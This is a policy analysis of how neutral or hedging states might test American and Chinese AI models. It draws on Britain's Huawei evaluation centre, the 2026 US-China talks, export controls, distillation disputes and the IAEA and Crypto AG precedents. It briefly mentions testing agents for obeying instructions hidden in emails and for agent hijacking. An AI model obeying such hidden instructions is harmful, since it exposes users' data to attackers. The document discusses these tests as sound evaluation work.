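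AI models have some advantages for testers, however. The centre had to build replicas of British telephone networks to see how Huawei's products behaved together, while a laboratory can send a model thousands of questions overnight. A state that has a model's weights can also retrain it or add filters without waiting for the developer. Britain, by contrast, depended on Huawei for repairs, and replacement work in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified an outdated operating system in Huawei's products. But testers must repeat all the tests on a retrained model, whereas a programmer who rewrites one faulty section of code can test mainly that section.

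The centre's workload gives a rough idea of the staff a state might need. In 2019 it had about 39 people and completed 42 product evaluations, four studies of whole networks and several special reports. At that rate of about one product evaluation per person, a team of five would complete about five a year. AI evaluations may take more or less work, but a small team can't examine every version of every model.

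Having to check multiple versions of the same product wasted much of the centre's time. Britain's four mobile companies used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The NCSC wanted Huawei to supply a single version but never got clear evidence that it would. A government that downloads a model can ensure there is a single version itself by requiring every ministry to use the same file.

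### Was Britain a hedging state?

Britain is one of America's closest allies and shares intelligence with it, so it was never neutral between Washington and Beijing. One could reasonably object that Britain's experience is weak evidence of what Singapore or Malaysia could do.

The objection applies most strongly to the testing itself. The Cabinet Office told the parliamentary committee that the centre's purpose was to reduce the risk from Huawei to about the level of established manufacturers, "including large American suppliers". Britain used American companies as the standard and had no equivalent centre for them. A hedging state that copied the arrangement for Chinese models alone would adopt the assumption that American models need less checking.

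Britain's purchasing, though, was somewhat like a hedging state's. It used Huawei alongside Western suppliers for years, and the NCSC expected companies to split their 4G access networks about equally between two vendors. In January 2020 Britain was still willing to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of new access networks, although the United States and Australia had taken a harder line.

The alliance may have influenced the reversal in July. The NCSC's published reasoning is technical and doesn't show how much weight ministers gave to relations with Washington. But the American rule applied to Huawei's suppliers worldwide, so a neutral country would have faced the same redesigned products and difficulty in testing them, though it could have accepted the risk and kept buying.

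A neutral country could also apply the NCSC's criteria for high-risk vendors to both American and Chinese companies. The criteria include the home government's influence over the company, that government's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and laws that let it direct the company against the customer's interests. The NCSC warned telephone companies not to assume that every high-risk vendor was Chinese. From Malaysia's point of view, an American AI provider that has to obey sudden export orders would meet at least some of these criteria.

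A hedging state may lack Britain's bargaining power. Huawei had a commercial reason to pay for the centre, because British approval could help it win over other governments. Chinese AI developers looking for foreign customers may see a similar benefit in passing a respected state's tests. American developers already have CAISI's evaluations to show customers, and would gain less from letting Malaysian or Indian testers work inside their companies.

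## Proposals for a neutral state to evaluate models for both sides

Britain's Huawei centre tested one Chinese company's products for one government. A neutral evaluator would be a state or body that received models from both American and Chinese developers and whose results both governments accepted. People who propose one often don't separate the jobs a small state can do alone from those that would need a treaty.

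### Four roles

A state can test models for its own use, so that its ministries know what they are buying. It can host joint tests by American and Chinese evaluators. It can publish comparable results on both countries' models. Or it can check whether the American and Chinese governments are each keeping an agreement between them.

| Role | Needed from Washington | Needed from Beijing | Needed from developers |
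|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for its own use | Nothing for ordinary accounts, unless an order like that of June 2026 returns | Nothing for public weights | An account, and consent for deeper tests of closed models |
| Hosting joint tests | Freedom for American evaluators to work beside Chinese ones | The same freedom for Chinese evaluators | Nothing, if the tests use open-weight models |
| Publishing comparable results | Assurance that export orders won't cut off the evaluator | Continued open releases, or licences to supply weights | The same depth of access from each, and no veto over publication |
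| Verifying an agreement | A signed agreement and inspection rights | The same | Entry to data centres, and records of training |

While the strongest American models stay closed, a published comparison can go little deeper than a customer's account allows.

Verification requires an inspector to check what companies and governments do, as well as how a model behaves. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims an inspector might check, such as that a set of chips is only running models, not training them, or that the model in use is the one that passed its tests. An inspector couldn't establish either claim by asking the model questions.

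### The US-Chinese talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a government dialogue on AI around their Beijing summit in May 2026. The two sides held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the leaders agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

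In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December there was no public report that the exchange on testing had taken place. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

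The two governments also disagree about who should set rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An evaluator under the UN would therefore suit Beijing better than Washington, even if its staff were fair.

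American experts disagree about what the talks can achieve. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese and American AI development. The analyst Paul Triolo, also cited, hopes for agreed red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers both goals too ambitious for the next phase. If so, a neutral verifier would have no agreement to verify for some time.

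### Testers without the power to decide

Even a useful exchange on testing might change little, because in both countries most of the people who can test models don't decide what happens to those models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but its agreements with developers are voluntary and it has no control over releases. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. It published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the next month, so the pause was short or did not cover Chinese models.

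China's Cyberspace Administration clears AI services for release and has focused mainly on controlling information. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but it lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the agencies that matter most. Laboratories such as Shanghai's can test for frontier risks but have no power over releases.

A neutral laboratory could therefore convince CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory without affecting any export order or product launch. Asia Society blames a similar problem for the collapse of the first US-Chinese talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, and the talks did not continue after the change of president. A state that offers to test for both sides should ask each government to name an official who will receive the results and has the authority to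 act on them.

### The case for a neutral evaluator

Few proponents describe a neutral testing laboratory in detail. Most argue more broadly that other states must do what the United States and China won't. Alex Capri argues in the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the two powers have chosen national advantage over cooperation on safety, so middle powers must build the international frameworks. Capri adds that middle powers will have to work closely with the Silicon Valley companies that supply most of their technology.

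Asia Society's account of the talks suggests a more specific reason to involve a third country, which could test both sides' models without either rival having to handle the other's. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, and the US government tends to interpret this as a demand for American technology. The Chinese government sees American laboratories working closely with US officials and concludes that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state.

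Sheehan offers a way to choose the subjects of shared tests. He proposes that the United States and China pursue "AI safety in parallel", sharing approaches to testing without relying on binding agreements or trust. But knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to knowing how to build it. He would accept sharing a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. By that standard, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in emails is a good candidate for sharing, while a detailed test of a model's ability to design new pathogens is a poor one.

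Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for technical exchange between the United States and China, since neither government wants such abilities to reach third parties. But a neutral evaluator is itself a third party, so both governments might prefer to exclude it from these tests.

A small state could also gain from testing models for both sides. A Belfer Center report on Singapore argues that great powers have little attention to spare for countries that aren't useful to them. Reliable tests could be useful to the United States and China, and to the many governments that buy models from both and can't afford to test them all.

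### What Singapore has offered

Singapore has come closest to offering to evaluate models for both sides. At a 2024 conference, Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, said the country wanted to be "a trusted and neutral place" for collaboration, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*. He had challenged the Singapore University of Technology and Design to become an institution where the best American and Chinese models worked side by side. He wanted to use the models together, but did not offer to test them for anyone else.

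In April 2025 Singapore brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and other countries. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. On risk assessment, *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, highlights precise and repeatable measurement and support for third-party audits. The Consensus also argues that competitors can share some safety work without losing an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety.

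The Consensus shows that American and Chinese scientists can agree in Singapore on what needs measuring. It does not propose a laboratory or commit either government to supplying a model or accepting a result.

A sceptic in Beijing could also point to Singapore's ties to the United States, including its sovereign fund's stake in Anthropic. In December 2025 Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, a non-binding agreement on AI and technology supply chains that the United States organised. The other signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Britain, according to Ng (2025), in *S'pore signs US-led agreement on AI and tech supply chains*.

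Chinese regulators may still claim jurisdiction over an organisation legally based in Singapore. They did so with Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, because it still had operations in China (Fortune, 2026). A testing laboratory that employed Chinese engineers or kept an office in Shanghai could face similar claims.

### Switzerland and other candidates

Switzerland is offering a meeting place by hosting the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Trustworthy and safe use of AI will be one of the summit's two priorities, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that President Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when he announced the summit. The city also hosted the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July 2026.

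ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) describes a consultation in which participants complained about summits that end in principles nobody carries out. They asked for practical measures, including audit templates and pilot projects, and several wanted Switzerland to show "proof of implementation". An agreed template for reporting safety tests would fit that request, and Switzerland could draft one without access to any models.

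Switzerland has the technical skill to do more. In 2025 its universities released Apertus, an open language model they trained on a public supercomputer. But Switzerland does not belong to the international network of AI institutes and has no record of joint testing comparable to Singapore's.

Other proposals are less neutral. The joint assessments proposed in Just Security would involve the United States and its partners, so Beijing would have little reason to regard them as neutral. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organisation would have its headquarters in Shanghai, so Washington would have little reason to regard it as neutral either. There is no public sign that any state has formally offered to test frontier models for both governments, or that both governments have asked a state to do so.

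### Leicht's argument about influence

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers can't steer frontier AI development in the United States or China, and that people who care about AI safety should stop asking them to try.

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has slipped repeatedly. He expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US administration against it. He thinks this kind of foreign regulation works best when few politicians are paying attention, and that governments now watch AI too closely for that. He is even less hopeful about a campaign for red lines at the UN, since the UN can't act against a major power that objects.

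Leicht also thinks these attempts do harm, because Americans come to see AI safety as a foreign project and governments elsewhere stop listening to advisers who want them to spend their limited influence on a global mission. He would rather middle powers protect themselves against criminal misuse of AI, prepare for economic disruption, and develop serious national strategies.

The argument counts heavily against neutral verification, which would require both powers to accept outside inspection of their most prized industry. Leicht sees no way that any US government would let another country dictate what it does on AI. The argument also gives reason to doubt that a poor score in Singapore would change how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model.

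Leicht's argument is compatible with a state testing the models it buys. A government that finds out which model leaks citizens' data when an attacker hides instructions in an email is protecting its own people, much as Leicht recommends. Publishing the results costs little extra and may help other buyers. Leicht also thinks middle powers that first become strong by pursuing their own interests might one day influence AI development.

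### Two export regimes

An evaluator that depends on both countries can lose access to either. Suppose each government has a one-in-five chance of cutting off the evaluator in any year, independently of the other. An institute that tests only American models has about an even chance of keeping its access for three years:

0.8³ = 51 per cent

An institute that has to compare both needs both to stay open:

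(0.8 × 0.8)³ = 26 per cent

The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, and the risks are probably linked, because one government may retaliate against the other's controls. The calculation also overstates the danger for open-weight Chinese models, because the institute could keep testing the copies it had downloaded. It could no longer publish a current comparison, however.

The rules could also interfere with daily work. The American rule on deemed exports applies to releases in third countries, so if a Singaporean institute received the weights of a controlled American model, a Chinese researcher on its staff might need a licence to see them. An institute that wants to be neutral might therefore have to separate its staff by nationality.

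On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. A neutral laboratory that let a Chinese developer's engineers run tests on its Nvidia chips would need to check whether the new limits applied.

In an earlier essay in AI Frontiers, Leicht expects that if both powers tightly restricted access to their best models, middle powers would have to choose one as a patron and prove that they could guard its technology. If the powers mainly want to sell AI, states can deal with both more easily. The 2026 controls make the first situation look more likely than it did in 2025, although both governments still allow most ordinary use.

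This objection has partial answers. Neither government has permanently barred foreigners from buying ordinary access, which is enough to test models for slant, performance in local languages and common safeguards. The institute could also seek standing permission from both governments before it hires staff or buys chips. If either refused, the institute would at least find out early that it couldn't do the deeper tests.

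### Leaks and distillation

An evaluator with privileged access may learn things a developer wants to keep secret. It might see a version of the model with safeguards off, the model's full reasoning, or the weak points of its filters. American developers particularly worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry had already responded to American threats over Kimi K3. It called the accusations baseless, said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a "double standard", according to CSET's translation of its statement,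 *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The ministry denies that the Chinese companies distilled American models, but it also defends distillation as common. The two positions are compatible, though the defense makes the denial less reassuring to American developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. A neutral evaluator needs to convince American developers that records from testing their models won't be used to train Chinese ones, and give Chinese developers the same assurance about American training. It can do this without settling who is right about distillation.

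The risk that a competitor will train a model on an evaluator's transcripts depends on the test. In 2025 DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 sample answers. An evaluator that puts 5,300 questions to a model eight times collects 42,400 answers, about 5 per cent of that number. Most would be short replies to safety questions, which a competitor would not find very useful. Long agent tests are more sensitive. Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each, can produce up to a billion tokens of a frontier model's work on a hard task. An institute could publish the scores from such tests and keep the transcripts confidential.

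Secure testing can still produce methods that other developers can use. Asia Society reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The agency also helped Anthropic develop a nuclear safeguards classifier, and other developers can now learn the method through an industry forum. But the agency is part of Anthropic's own government, and a foreign laboratory would have to earn trust from scratch.

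Chinese developers fear instead that the United States will use a neutral laboratory's findings to justify a ban on their models. Even a good score might not protect a developer. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus products of Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, not because of how well the products worked.

### The atomic agency and Crypto AG

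Supporters of international AI inspections often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors can enter nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements allowing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's template for these agreements came only in the early 1970s. The paper considers an AI agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage and China's objections to chip controls.

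The precedent only partly fits the US-Chinese case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have no such obligation and choose which civilian sites to open. But a neutral AI verifier would need to inspect the leading powers. When Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they sent their own inspectors to each other's bases instead of relying on a neutral state.

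A supplier that sells itself as neutral may not be, as the case of Crypto AG shows. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought it, and they rigged machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the arrangement in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Swiss intelligence had known about it since 1993.

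According to the Post, the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. The company's Swiss reputation reassured many smaller countries but not the two rivals with the most reason to be suspicious. A neutral evaluator would have to persuade similarly suspicious governments, so it needs procedures both sides can check for themselves.

### Safeguards for the evaluator

Separate secure rooms would do most to prevent leaks. The institute could test American models in one and Chinese models in the other, with different staff and no network connection between them. Only scores and a small number of reviewed answers would leave each room. A third team would mark those answers without knowing which model wrote them. This arrangement would cost more than one shared laboratory, and the two testing teams would need the same training so that differences in skill don't affect the scores.

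The institute should publish its methods before it tests anything, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rules. To keep some questions private and still prove that it didn't change them, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before the test and release the file when it retires the questions. Anyone can then check that the file matches the hash.

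Developers should have time, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors and write a response, which the institute would print beside the results. They should not be able to delay or remove a finding. If a developer refuses access, the report should record the refusal next to the scores of that developer's competitors, because otherwise companies could avoid embarrassing results by refusing.

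Crypto AG's owners hid their identity from its customers, so the institute should disclose its owners and funders, and any investments its government holds in the developers. Two outside auditors, one acceptable to each side, could inspect the institute's records every year. They could also check that dangerous findings went to American and Chinese developers on the same timetable, and that neither country's intelligence service saw them first.

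### Prospects for each role

A hedging state can already test models for its own use. The objections to evaluating models for both sides hardly apply to this, because the state needs neither government to accept its results. The main gap is that it can't inspect the internals of closed American models, and calling itself neutral won't persuade their developers to give it access.

Hosting joint tests looks feasible if scientists run them, but governments are unlikely to take part. Singapore already has American and Chinese partners in its red-teaming challenges. A sensible next step is to repeat the exercise in which three institutes got different scores from the same Llama model, this time with a Chinese laboratory and an open-weight model from each country. The organisers would not need the developers' permission, but they would need legal advice about some partners, since the Beijing Academy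 of Artificial Intelligence has been on the US Entity List since 2025. CAISI's participation would require a political decision in Washington, and nothing in the 2026 talks suggests that one is close.

A neutral state can publish some comparable results now. GovTech's public leaderboard already scores American and Chinese models on the same three tests, using ordinary access. Singapore or another state could add tests for political slant and agent hijacking with the same access. Buyers could use the results even if the American and Chinese governments ignored them. Comparing the models' full capabilities requires versions with safeguards turned off, which no state that deploys both countries' models has yet received. Until that changes, a state that publishes a deep test of a Chinese model beside a shallow test of an American one should label them as different tests.

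Verifying a US-Chinese agreement isn't feasible for now, mainly because the two governments have agreed on so little that could be verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that if they did agree on limits, verification would matter because neither would hold back without being able to tell whether the other was doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement, in which a coalition led by both countries would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips.

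Some of the methods are simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, possible within a few years, that would use special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The separate site could confirm facts about a model without revealing the model itself. Singapore or Switzerland might be a good place for it, although the United States would attach conditions to any American chips used there.

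The same work predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions would be similarly hard to check. Proving that an officer made a decision, and did not simply approve a machine's recommendation, is much harder than counting the chips in a building.
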